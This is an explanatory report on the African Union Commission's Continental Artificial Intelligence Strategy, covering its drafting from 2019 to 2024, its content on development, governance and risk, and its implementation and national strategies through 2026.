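# The African Union Commission and the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy

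## The Commission and the road to the Strategy, 2019 to July 2024

The African Union Commission, based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, is the permanent executive and secretariat of the African Union, an organisation of 55 African states. In 2024 the Commission drafted the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy), a common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) for 2025 to 2030, and ministers of the member states endorsed it in Accra, Ghana, that July. The Strategy recommends how African governments should develop and use AI and guard against its harms. It is not legally binding, so its effect depends on what the states, the Commission and their funders do afterwards.

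### Who drafts, who decides, who carries out

The Commission writes policies and coordinates the work on them, but it cannot enact them. Specialist ministers, who sit in fourteen technical committees, review a draft first. One of these committees covers communication and information technology (ICT). According to an African Union media advisory, the committees provide expert input to the Executive Council. The Council, made up of ministers, usually foreign ministers, decides on policies such as the Strategy. The Assembly of heads of state and government ranks above it and is the Union's highest body. National governments are then mostly responsible for carrying out a policy. They have to turn it into national policy or law, which the Union calls domestication, and the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, helps them.

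A treaty requires more steps. In February 2024 the Executive Council dealt with both kinds of text in one document, the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), and sent a draft protocol on digital trade to the Assembly for adoption. After the Assembly adopts a treaty, each state decides whether to ratify it, and the treaty takes effect only once enough states have done so. It binds only the states that ratify it. In the same document, the council counted 44 states that had ratified the Union's protocol on women's rights and 11 that had not.

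The formal process for a strategy ends when the council endorses it and asks states to support it, without ratification. In the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) from Accra, the council prefaced its decision endorsing the Strategy with a warning that it "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". The council had used almost the same sentence in February, so the warning was not aimed at AI. But it means the endorsement by itself created no budget, office or obligation.

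### Groundwork, 2019 to 2023

The Union's work on a common AI policy goes back to an Egyptian proposal. ICT ministers and delegates from 38 member states met in Sharm el-Sheikh in October 2019, and there Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, called for an African expert group on AI, according to the African Union's *Ministerial Report* (2019). The ministers took up the idea in the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019). They asked the member states to set up a working group with three tasks:

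- to study a common African stance on AI;
- to study a capacity-building framework for the whole continent;
- to study an AI think tank that would assess projects and recommend joint ones, in line with Agenda 2063, the Union's fifty-year development plan.

The group first met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* reported that an African AI strategy was already on its agenda, and that members compared the approaches of Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt. The strategy took another four and a half years. As for the think tank, the Commission received a more modest assignment in 2024, to compile an inventory of the think tanks and research centres already working on AI in Africa.

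The ministers at Sharm el-Sheikh also had before them the African Union's broader *Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)*. Member states had until 8 November, not quite two weeks, to send further comments, and the Executive Council endorsed the text in early 2020. The strategy aims to create a single digital market for the continent and treats AI as one technology among many. In the 2019 draft, the African Union listed AI beside robotics, blockchain and drones as a chance for Africa to leapfrog older technology. The strategy describes preparation for AI, 5G and connected devices as "fundamental", in a line quoted by ITWeb Africa. The line is about readiness and sets no rules for AI, and the OECD catalogues the whole document as non-binding. The document gave the later AI Strategy a framework, including the list of core sectors where AI should be used, such as agriculture,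 health and education.

In 2021, AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of experts, followed with *AI for Africa*, a text wholly about AI. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) counts it among its forerunners. The panel treated AI chiefly as an economic question. It addressed the fear of job losses and considered how using AI in farming, health care, finance, telecommunications, transport, water management and mining could create jobs. It emphasized skills, infrastructure, research, regulation and partnerships, all of which reappear in the Strategy. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights addressed rights separately, in a resolution it passed the same year.

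Two further instruments deal with data. The Data Policy Framework of 2022 arose from another request made at Sharm el-Sheikh. It too is guidance, and serves as a blueprint for national data governance systems. It bears on AI because it concerns who may collect, share and move the data that developers use to build AI systems. In February 2024 the Executive Council endorsed an implementation plan and a self-assessment tool for the framework, and asked the Commission to coordinate a mechanism for cross-border data flows.

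The Union's one treaty in this group is the Malabo Convention, on cyber security and personal data protection. In the states that have ratified it, the convention gives legal force to the protection of personal data, including data that AI systems collect and process, though it is not a law on AI as such. The Assembly adopted it in 2014, but it did not enter into force until 8 June 2023. ICT ministers had pressed for faster ratification in 2019, and in November 2023 they committed to seeking more ratifications, as the African Union's *African ministers rally more action to bridge the digital divide and inequalities* (2023) records. The Strategy, by contrast, went from mandate to endorsement in five months, surely in part because no state had to ratify it.

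### The drafting, November 2023 to July 2024

In November 2023 the ICT ministers met in Addis Ababa and approved a conceptual framework that set the main elements of an AI strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its 44th session, on 14 and 15 February 2024, and told the Commission to speed up work on the Strategy and a roadmap for implementing it.

Much of the hurry came from United Nations negotiations on a Global Digital Compact, which governments were preparing for the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Executive Council wanted an African Digital Compact ready as the continent's contribution. The African compact states Africa's common vision for digital technology and was meant to give African negotiators one position. The council asked for an extra meeting of ICT ministers in the first half of 2024 to approve it, and the Strategy went through approval on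 the same timetable.

Amani Abou-Zeid, the Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, led the drafting, and Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy officer in her department, coordinated the technical team. A task force also contributed, drawing on other Commission departments, AUDA-NEPAD, the 2019 working group, UN agencies and the regional economic communities (blocs such as the East African Community). In the acknowledgements, the African Union also names Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, without giving their affiliations. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) described Adams as a lead consultant appointed by the Commission and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to draft the text.

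As well as advising, UNESCO appointed a consultant jointly with the Commission, helped to run the public consultations and gave money. Outside funding is normal for the Union. International partners cover 77.5% of programme spending in the 2025 budget, which the Executive Council approved in Accra. UNESCO also had an interest in the Strategy's content. Its member states had adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and it was helping countries to apply it. The Strategy describes the Recommendation as the first universal framework for the ethics of AI.

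The Commission held four online consultations in April 2024, on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethical governance, African capabilities, and regional and international cooperation. The African Union (2024) promised sessions open to all stakeholders. Lydia Gachungi (2024) announced them on the evening of Thursday 18 April in *AU AI continental Strategy Online Consultations*, an email from UNESCO to a Kenyan policy list. The first session began at one o'clock the next afternoon, the fourth was on 24 April, and written comments were due on the 25th. The Commission may have told others earlier, but the email gave its recipients only a week to comment on a continental strategy meant to run to 2030. Kristophina Shilongo, writing with the civil society groups Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, objected to the short notice.

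Experts from the member states reviewed the text on 11 and 12 June, and the ICT ministers approved it on 13 June. The African Union's *Report of the 2nd Extraordinary Session of the STC on Communication* (2024) confirms these dates. More than 130 ministers and experts took part online. The chair, Nthati Moorosi of Lesotho, asked for Africa's needs to be taken into account in global work on the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend.

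The Union posted its statement online on 17 June, as Nairametrics (2024) reported, and some accounts, such as Digital Policy Alert (2024), wrongly give that as the date on which the Union adopted the Strategy. The statement's headline, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (African Union, 2024), could also confuse readers, because further down the Commission explains that the Executive Council had yet to consider the Strategy.

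The Executive Council endorsed the Strategy and the African Digital Compact together at its 45th session, in Accra on 18 and 19 July. Abou-Zeid said in an interview on 19 July that the approval had come the day before, according to CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024). The council asked member states to support both texts and to promote the Strategy in global talks on AI. It asked the Commission to organise an African conference on AI in 2025, to develop further AI strategies for sectors such as health and agriculture, and to send both documents to the UN Secretary-General. It turned to the African Development Bank, the World Bank, Afreximbank and others for funding.

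### What changed between May and July

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a full draft dated May 2024, shows some of what the Commission and the ministers changed in the last two months. The structure changed little. The draft's summary referred to sixteen policy recommendations and, a few lines later, fourteen action areas, while the final text has fifteen of each. The added action area covers information integrity and media literacy, a subject that already had its own section in the May draft.

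The changes to the implementation plan matter more. The May draft had an annex with a theory of change, a diagram of how the planned activities should lead to results. The final version omits the diagram, though "ToC" remains in its list of abbreviations. A section on raising money replaced one headed "Summary of Actions and Outcomes". The final text still has a timeframe and adds a call for action that assigns tasks to the Commission, member states, companies and donors. The first task listed for the Commission is to develop a five-year implementation plan. The Executive Council had asked in February for a strategy together with its roadmap, but the strategy it endorsed in July left the detailed plan for later.

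The executive summary said less about rights in July than it had in May. The May version listed gender equality and freedom of expression among the benefits of AI. The July version omits both but keeps access to information. It no longer lists ethnic minorities among the groups at risk of discrimination, or racial stereotypes among the harms of generative AI. It also drops a passage calling for African start-ups to check their products for effects on human rights. These omissions matter because a minister short of time may read only the summary, but they are not a retreat across the whole document. The guiding principles of the final text uphold gender equality and rule out discrimination by race or ethnic origin.

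In the May version, the African Union wrote that ministers had asked the Commission in 2019 to set up the AI working group. The final text correctly states that they asked the member states. The May acknowledgements also credit UNESCO with "Technical and Financial support", while the July version mentions only technical support.

### AUDA-NEPAD's own AI papers

While Abou-Zeid's department worked on the Strategy, AUDA-NEPAD was producing its own white paper on regulating AI and adopting it responsibly, as well as a continental AI roadmap. AUDA-NEPAD (2024) subtitled the draft roadmap, which covered 2024 to 2033, as a contribution towards a continental strategy. This suggests that the agency was supplying material to the Commission.

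On 25 April 2024, the last day for comments on the Commission's text, Barbara Glover of AUDA-NEPAD was due to speak at CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's *The African Union AI Continental Strategy* (2024) announced that she would present the work of the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies in drafting the continental strategy, due by July. Observers outside Addis Ababa could reasonably have wondered which body was writing the strategy.

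The Commission's and AUDA-NEPAD's work on AI thus overlapped in subject and in time. It is harder to judge how much effort this wasted. The Strategy's acknowledgements name three AUDA-NEPAD staff, so the two teams were in contact. The later version of AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap covers 2025 to 2030, the same years as the Strategy, which suggests that the agency aligned its plans with the Strategy. The Executive Council regarded duplication as a general problem. In Accra it reminded the Commission of a July 2022 order, not specific to AI and still not carried out, to set up a working group on overlaps among the Union's organs, agencies and departments, with AUDA-NEPAD as a member. Of the competing AI texts, the council endorsed only the Commission's.

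## What the Strategy says about development, governance and risk

The Strategy is subtitled *Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity*, and most of it covers how farms, clinics, schools, companies and government offices could use AI, and what Africa lacks to build its own. Governance and risk take up less space, although the governance chapter contains the boldest proposals.

### Definition, focus areas and sectors

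The Strategy notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of AI, and defines it as computer systems that simulate human intelligence to achieve objectives that humans have identified. Such systems may learn, sense, predict, recommend, reason, plan, operate autonomously or be creative. This covers almost anything from a crop-price forecast to a chatbot. A definition this broad does little harm in a policy, but a parliament could not copy it into a law, because companies could not tell which of their products the law covered.

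The executive summary has five focus areas: the benefits of AI, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, cooperation, and investment. The body of the text has a sixth, an inclusive framework for governance and regulation, which the summary treats as part of managing risk. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, regard governance as the foundation for all the other areas. The fifteen action areas fall into four rough groups:

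- rules: governance and regulation, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security;
- use: the public sector, priority sectors of the economy, private companies, and start-ups;
- capabilities: data and computing, information integrity and media literacy, skills, and research;
- money and cooperation: investment, cooperation within Africa, a part in global AI governance, and partnerships with the rest of the world.

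The Strategy's top three sectors are agriculture, health and education, because African economies are agrarian and both Agenda 2063 and the UN's development goals stress health and education. In agriculture, it points to small tools that already diagnose crop diseases, predict prices and help farmers get financial services. In health, it asks for AI that deals with infectious diseases and the care of mothers and children. It is most careful about education, where it advises governments to check AI systems before schools use them and to weigh the "unproven" value of AI in education against more urgent needs.

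The Commission wants a centre of excellence for each of these sectors to study and share examples of AI in use. It sets no targets for harvests, diagnoses or literacy. The priorities are not binding. For example, Akana and King'ori point out that Rwanda's national policy also covers construction, banking, digital payments and e-commerce.

Still, the choice of sectors is a step towards practical policy. The Bennett School (2025) traced the Union's statements on AI since 2017 and found that they had moved from grand proclamations, one of which called AI humanity's last invention, to instructions for particular sectors.

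### The economic case

The economic estimates are the weakest part of the Strategy. The African Union credits the consulting firm PwC with the claim that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". But a passage on the African free trade area puts the continent's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion. By that figure, $1.5 trillion is 44% of GDP, and 6% would be about $200 billion.

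The $1.5 trillion figure may be derived from a global estimate. The Strategy also cites PwC for a worldwide gain of $15.7 trillion by 2030, and mentions estimates of what Africa would gain by capturing a tenth of the global AI market. A tenth of $15.7 trillion is a little under $1.6 trillion. If the $1.5 trillion was calculated this way, it is a hypothetical market share, not a forecast for Africa.

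The Strategy estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could bring Africa $110 to $220 billion a year. This assumes that Africa obtains 5% of the global gain, which the consultancy McKinsey puts at $2.2 to $4.4 trillion a year, but the Strategy gives no grounds for the 5%. The share seems generous given the Strategy's other figures. It equates PwC's $15.7 trillion with 14% of world GDP, which implies a world economy of about $112 trillion and an African share of 3%. Africa would therefore have to gain more from generative AI than the size of its economy would suggest, despite the shortages of data, powerful computers and trained people that the Strategy describes. The continent has only 1.8% of the world's large data centres, and these meet about a tenth of its demand.

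The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy acknowledges that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking, and that its effects on employment are poorly understood. A finance minister should give this lack of evidence more weight than forecasts of trillions in economic gains. Results from individual projects in farming or health would make a better case for spending, and the sector chapters recommend that governments collect them.

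### How the governance model works

The Commission's model begins with laws that countries already have. Akana and King'ori break it down into five activities, which build on one another:

1. Governments enforce existing laws and amend them where AI causes new harms. The relevant laws include those on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition, intellectual property and access to information.
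2. With help from the Union and the regional economic communities, governments look for gaps. Examples are labour protection for gig workers, standards for public bodies that buy AI, and approval of AI as a medical device.
3. They write national AI strategies after open public consultations.
4. They introduce ways to assess AI systems. One is UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which helps a project team work out how its system could affect people.
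5. African researchers keep studying new risks and whether the rules work. They also support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under close supervision, for a limited time or in a limited area.

This order suits governments with few AI specialists, because a data protection authority can act on an AI system without waiting for an AI law. Akana and King'ori note that authorities in Senegal and Morocco have already acted against facial recognition. Some African data protection laws also restrict automated decisions that have legal effects on a person.

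The legal foundation is uneven, though. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) counted 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, but they consider enforcement a problem. Akana and King'ori warn of fragmentation because countries have different privacy procedures, security safeguards and transparency requirements. Only 15 of the 55 member states had ratified the Malabo Convention, which was meant to harmonise data protection laws. In *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), the Global Center on AI Governance names data governance and international partnerships as critical gaps. This fits Akana and King'ori's reading that the model relies most on the kind of law that countries have yet to harmonise.

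The Strategy follows the five activities with a list of actions, some of which would require much more of governments and developers. The Commission proposes public registers of the AI systems in use in member states, showing whom each system may affect, what incidents it has caused and how to complain. It also wants rewards for people who find biases and high-risk faults, including through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Independent national institutions would oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give redress to people whose rights a system had violated. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant impact on African societies.

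The ethics board is the closest thing in the Strategy to a licensing authority, but it lacks power because the Strategy sets no threshold for "large-scale", does not make applications compulsory and attaches no consequence to a refusal. The Strategy identifies the lack of powerful computers as one of Africa's main barriers to training large models, so the board would probably have few applicants. It would have no power over American or Chinese developers unless governments made its approval a condition for selling in Africa.

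Registers would be easier to start, since a government can at least list the systems it runs itself. But the Strategy gives little guidance on how to do this. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, found that the Strategy strongly endorses transparency but leaves the practical details underdeveloped. Its call for action includes none of these four proposals.

### Four classes of risk, and the EU's tiers

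The Strategy sorts the risks of AI into four classes. Environmental risks come from the energy and water that data centres use, from emissions and from electronic waste. System-level risks are bias and the misuse of personal data. Structural risks affect whole economies and societies: wider gender gaps, job losses, unequal access to AI and the use of creative work without permission. Risks to African values include disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misappropriation of indigenous knowledge.

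The boundaries between the four classes of risk are loose. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* attributes the same four classes to the Strategy, but it lists bias and privacy as structural risks and threats to democracy as system-level risks. The more important problem is that a regulator could not use the classes to decide what a company must do, because they sort harms rather than AI systems.

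The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. It puts strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots. Most remaining systems face few new duties. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. The act is binding law in every EU country, though its duties take effect in stages. National authorities and the European Commission enforce it, and a company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

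The African Union Commission recommends "risk-based" regulation, but the Strategy does not list banned or high-risk uses, create a regulator with powers across the continent or set fines. It warns about bias, privacy and unlawful surveillance, for example, but has no rule on whether an African police force may buy facial recognition. Enwereazu observes that how far the Strategy takes effect will depend on political will in each country.

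Comparing a strategy with a law is a little unfair, because the strategy usually comes first. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) instead compares the African Strategy with the EU's own early steps. The European Commission set out its approach to AI in April 2018, and its plan of December 2018 already hinted at legislation to fill gaps in safety and liability rules. Yilma and Wodajo find no such path in the African Strategy, either to a continental treaty or to softer common rules. They think its main purpose was different. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, told the Executive Council that the Strategy would serve as an advocacy instrument in the UN negotiations.

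Their criticism is less convincing for national law, because the Commission proposes to develop model AI legislation that member states could adapt. They are more convincing when they object that the Strategy refers governments to foreign examples. It lists the EU AI Act, a Canadian AI and Data Act and a UK AI regulation as emerging best practices, but Canada had not enacted its bill and the UK had no such regulation.

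### Principles, and the debt to UNESCO

The Strategy is closer to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is also not binding. The African Union counts ten principles in the Recommendation. Four protect the privacy and autonomy of people affected by AI systems and guard them against harm and discrimination. The other six are that AI should be transparent, inclusive, sustainable and useful to society, and that the people behind it should act responsibly and be accountable for what it does. The Strategy has eight principles of its own. Both sets cover transparency, inclusion, non-discrimination and social benefit. The Commission's list begins with "local first", which means that AI in Africa should above all address African problems with African solutions, and it includes a separate principle on cooperation among African states.

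Privacy and accountability are not among the eight, though both come up in the governance chapter. Human autonomy is also missing, which is surprising because the Strategy cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control.

Commentators disagree about whether the Strategy takes a distinctly African approach. The Global Center on AI Governance praised it as distinctly rights-driven and inclusive, but two of the Center's staff, Rachel Adams and Ayantola Alayande, had worked on the text. Yilma and Wodajo believe that much of the Strategy follows concepts from Western intergovernmental bodies. They note that in March 2024, while the text was still being prepared, Commission officials and drafters met the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to exchange information on AI policy.

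The treatment of Ubuntu, a philosophy that places the community above the individual, supports their view. The Strategy mentions Ubuntu in the summary and in a table as an example of African values, but leaves it out of the guiding principles and does not explain how a developer or regulator should apply it.

### Safety, and what is thin

The safety chapter begins by defining safety mostly in terms of security. In a safe and secure system, unauthorised people cannot gain access, data does not leak, and any breach is quickly found and contained. Segun and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to mean preventing any unintended harm, and reserve "security" for protection against malicious interference. By the Strategy's definition, a medical system that gave wrong diagnoses but had not been hacked would count as safe.

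The chapter then lists three kinds of threat from generative AI. Digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. In politics, fake media could erode public trust in institutions. Physical threats arise as AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems. The Strategy credits the list to a UK government paper on risks up to 2025, the year work on the Strategy was due to begin. The chapter does not mention AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

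The Commission proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security, a centre of excellence to analyse risks, an expert group on peace and security, and stronger national cybersecurity. It promises technical standards for safety in the executive summary but names none in the safety chapter. Segun and colleagues think the Strategy puts too little emphasis on technical measures, such as reliable systems for detecting misinformation. Enwereazu says it lacks practical guidance for countering terrorists who use AI.

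The Strategy uses the phrase "existential risks", meaning threats to the survival of humanity, once, in a recommendation that the Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance and on AI's "future planetary and existential risks". It does not analyse these risks. Nor does it discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The closest it comes is the proposed ethics board and a call for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks.

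### Whether the ordering of risks is right

There is a good case for putting bias, disinformation, job losses and dependence first, because people in Africa already face these harms. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned the accounts of a group that used ChatGPT to generate comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. Ugandan police say facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 people. Gender-guessing software has changed since 2018, and identifying suspects is a different task, but a similar bias in the police system could put innocent people in custody.

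The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* likewise describes the continent as especially vulnerable to technological dependence, harmful data extraction and exploitative working conditions.

African governments also have more power over these problems than over the most advanced models. They can decide what the police buy, how companies treat the workers who label data, and where old electronics end up, but they cannot easily inspect a model that a company trains in California. According to Segun and colleagues, Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of advanced models. A strategy that concentrated on loss of control might have given ministers little they could do at home.

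But dependence on foreign models is also a reason to study their worst failures, since a country that imports a model also imports its faults. Segun and colleagues argue that advanced AI poses risks everywhere, though their effects will be unequal, and that these risks could be more severe where resources are scarce. They warn that AI coding tools can find vulnerabilities in poorly defended government websites and break into them. A government can prepare for such attacks, and ask for safety tests before it buys a model, without influencing how the company trains it. Few governments are preparing. In the Global Center's index of responsible AI, with data from November 2021 to November 2023, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

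The Strategy's emphasis on present harms is therefore defensible, but its omission of the gravest harms is much less so. It could have spent a few pages on them and still put agriculture, health and education first. Those pages would also have given the Commission something to contribute to the global debates on existential risk that it wants to join on Africa's behalf.

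## Carrying out the Strategy, 2025 and 2026

### Timetable, money and monitoring

The Strategy has two phases, separated by a year of review in 2027. In the first, covering 2025 and 2026, the African Union planned to lay the foundations with governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising, and training for officials. The core projects start in the second phase, in 2028. Some reports give the wrong dates. RegTech Africa, for example, has the second phase running from 2027 to 2030, so its readers would expect the core projects to start a year too early.

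The first phase ends in December 2026, but very few of its commitments have deadlines. The Union said it would create an advisory board and designate centres of excellence in 2025 or 2026. It promised only to begin most of the other work, so an unfinished index, for example, is not yet overdue.

The Union set no budget for the Strategy as a whole or for any action in it. It plans to write a financing strategy, hold two financing forums by 2030, and set up a regional fund with development, private and philanthropic money. It also wants African governments and companies to be the main investors, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities", which broadly means AI that Africans control. That will be hard. In the third quarter of 2025, African AI start-ups raised $14 million of the $47.8 billion that venture capital investors put into AI companies worldwide, according to the Social Science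 Research Council, an American research organisation.

The Union leaves it to member states to turn the strategy into national policy, and most have set aside little money for this. According to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), Kenya has a $1.1 billion budget, but only a few governments have dedicated AI budgets that run for several years. Most depend on donors or on general ICT funds, which officials can easily divert.

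To monitor progress, the Union plans an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard, and expects member states to evaluate their own budgets and targets. The index is meant to measure each state against the priorities in its own AI strategy, so it would have little to measure in a country without one. The Commission wants to use the 2027 review to refine its indicators, so it needs to have indicators in place before then.

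Outside organisations already keep simpler records. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists national strategies as of April 2026, and Research ICT Africa's *National AI strategies and policies in Africa map* describes the state of policy in each country. Both mainly track what governments have adopted or are drafting, which is much easier to observe than what they have carried out.

### New leaders and three summits

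Mahmoud Ali Youssouf became Chairperson of the Commission in 2025, as the first phase began, and Lerato Mataboge succeeded Abou-Zeid as Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy. Both attended the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, that April. The Ethiopian News Agency (ENA) reported in *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025) that the Union was supporting member states "through its five-year implementation plan". The Strategy had made this plan the Commission's first task, but no published text of it can be found. ENA did not say whether this was AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa*.

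The summit ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The Datasphere Initiative's *Reflections from Kigali* records that the declaration included a commitment to strong data governance. The declaration also proposed an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion, more than 4,000 times what African AI start-ups raised in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the Peace and Security Council, the Union's standing body for preventing and managing conflict, was still asking the Commission to set up an AI fund. The request, in the Council's *Communiqué* of 16 April 2026, mentions neither Kigali nor an amount.

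In May 2025 the Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, held a policy dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa. Participants came from more than 40 African countries. According to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*, an account from PIDA, the Union's infrastructure programme, they declared AI a strategic priority and promised to work together on infrastructure, data, computing and skills. The event arguably satisfied the Executive Council's request for an African conference on AI in 2025, and the organisers planned another for February 2026.

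Mataboge was more specific than the communiqué, naming four obstacles: infrastructure, skills, a lack of good datasets, and funding. She also pointed out that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. A continental fund that invested in the same countries as private investors would do little for most member states.

At its summit on 14 and 15 February 2026, the Assembly made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the Union's champion for AI and digital health. He had spoken at the dialogue the year before. The Assembly also put new technologies in the Union's theme for 2027, alongside the single African air transport market. The Strategy is due for review that same year, so the theme could help the Commission by getting heads of government to pay more attention to the review.

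### The promises of the first phase

The best evidence on two of the promised institutions is the April 2026 communiqué, in which the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI" and to "explore the establishment" of an African centre of excellence on AI. So with eight months of the first phase left, the fund did not exist and the centre was still a proposal.

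Both requests include the words "following due process". A fund and a centre have the financial and structural implications that the Executive Council had warned against in Accra. Each probably needs its own decision, which takes time. The Union can launch funds, though, and at the February summit it started one, separate from the AI fund, for education, science, technology and innovation with the African Development Bank, according to Capital Ethiopia's *The Continental Strategy Shifts focus to green and digital economy by 2034* (2026).

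In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the source named does not show the body or tool in operation.

| Promise in the Strategy | Position by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | Mentioned in April 2025 as already in use; no trace of a published text | ENA |
| Advisory board, due by the end of 2026 | Unconfirmed; the Union has an Advisory Group on AI, but for governance, peace and security | African Union Peace and Security Council |
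| Ethics board | Unconfirmed; not in the April 2026 communiqué | African Union Peace and Security Council |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Unconfirmed; the May 2025 dialogue was about developing and regulating AI in general | PIDA |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Unconfirmed; in April 2026 the Commission had still to "explore" a general AI centre | African Union Peace and Security Council |
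| Readiness index | Unconfirmed; the OECD lists strategies but does not score countries | OECD |
| Monitoring dashboard | Unconfirmed; the existing online map is not the Union's | Research ICT Africa |
| Regional fund | Not yet established in April 2026 | African Union Peace and Security Council |

The lack of confirmation does not show that the Commission broke its promises. It may have appointed a board or started on an index without much publicity. Other organisations' work should also not be credited to the Commission. In October 2026, Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reported on a new Africa Public Interest AI Council that will advise governments, and Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reported on a new centre for AI standards. Their work resembles that of the Strategy's advisory board and safety centre, but this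 does not make them Commission bodies.

The plan needs publicity so that ministries know what to follow. Development Diaries' *AI Is Already Deciding for Africans, But Who Is Protecting Them?* urged the Commission to bring governments, civil society and young people together before the end of 2026, and called for audits of how AI is actually used.

### National strategies

The Strategy's annex listed six countries that had their own AI strategies in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The OECD's list of April 2026 has seventeen, adding Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria, Tunisia, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The true number may be sixteen, since the OECD also puts Lesotho among the countries still developing a strategy. Either way, more than two thirds of the 55 member states had no AI strategy.

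The number of strategies seems to have almost tripled in under two years, but part of the increase comes from different ways of counting. The OECD dates Tunisia's strategy to 2022 and Ghana's to 2023, yet the Union's annex includes neither. Ghana's cabinet approved its strategy only in February 2026, according to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*. Counting only the countries outside the annex whose governments adopted or approved a strategy in 2025 or 2026 gives about seven: Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, a 2025 survey, cites a count of at least twelve national strategies but only three fully developed policy frameworks.

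At the end of November 2026, Gabon was finalising a national AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). Zimbabwe's cabinet had just approved a charter of ethical principles to go with its strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). South Africa was still at the framework stage on 5 December (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). Its government had withdrawn a draft policy in April because it contained false citations generated by the AI tools that officials used to help write it.

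It is hard to tell whether these texts follow the Strategy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it the "anchor" document for AI policy in Africa, but several governments wrote their strategies before it existed. The OECD finds that agriculture, health, education and public administration recur as priorities. This matches the Strategy, but most governments on the continent would probably have chosen those sectors without it.

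Others see different influences. Yilma and Mutung'u argue in *AI regulation in Africa* that African strategies often draw on the EU's approach and should start from African realities instead. Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* describes national paths that diverge depending on the state's capacity and how much foreign companies value access to its market. A better test of the Strategy's influence would be whether governments adopt its more unusual proposals, such as public registers of AI systems.

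Kenya has gone further than most countries towards carrying out its plans. It has published a strategy and an implementation roadmap, with a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027. This target is only distantly related to AI, but progress towards it is easy to verify. Williams reports that the first two phases of the network reached all 47 counties and that the current phase is meant to reach 1,450 sub-counties.

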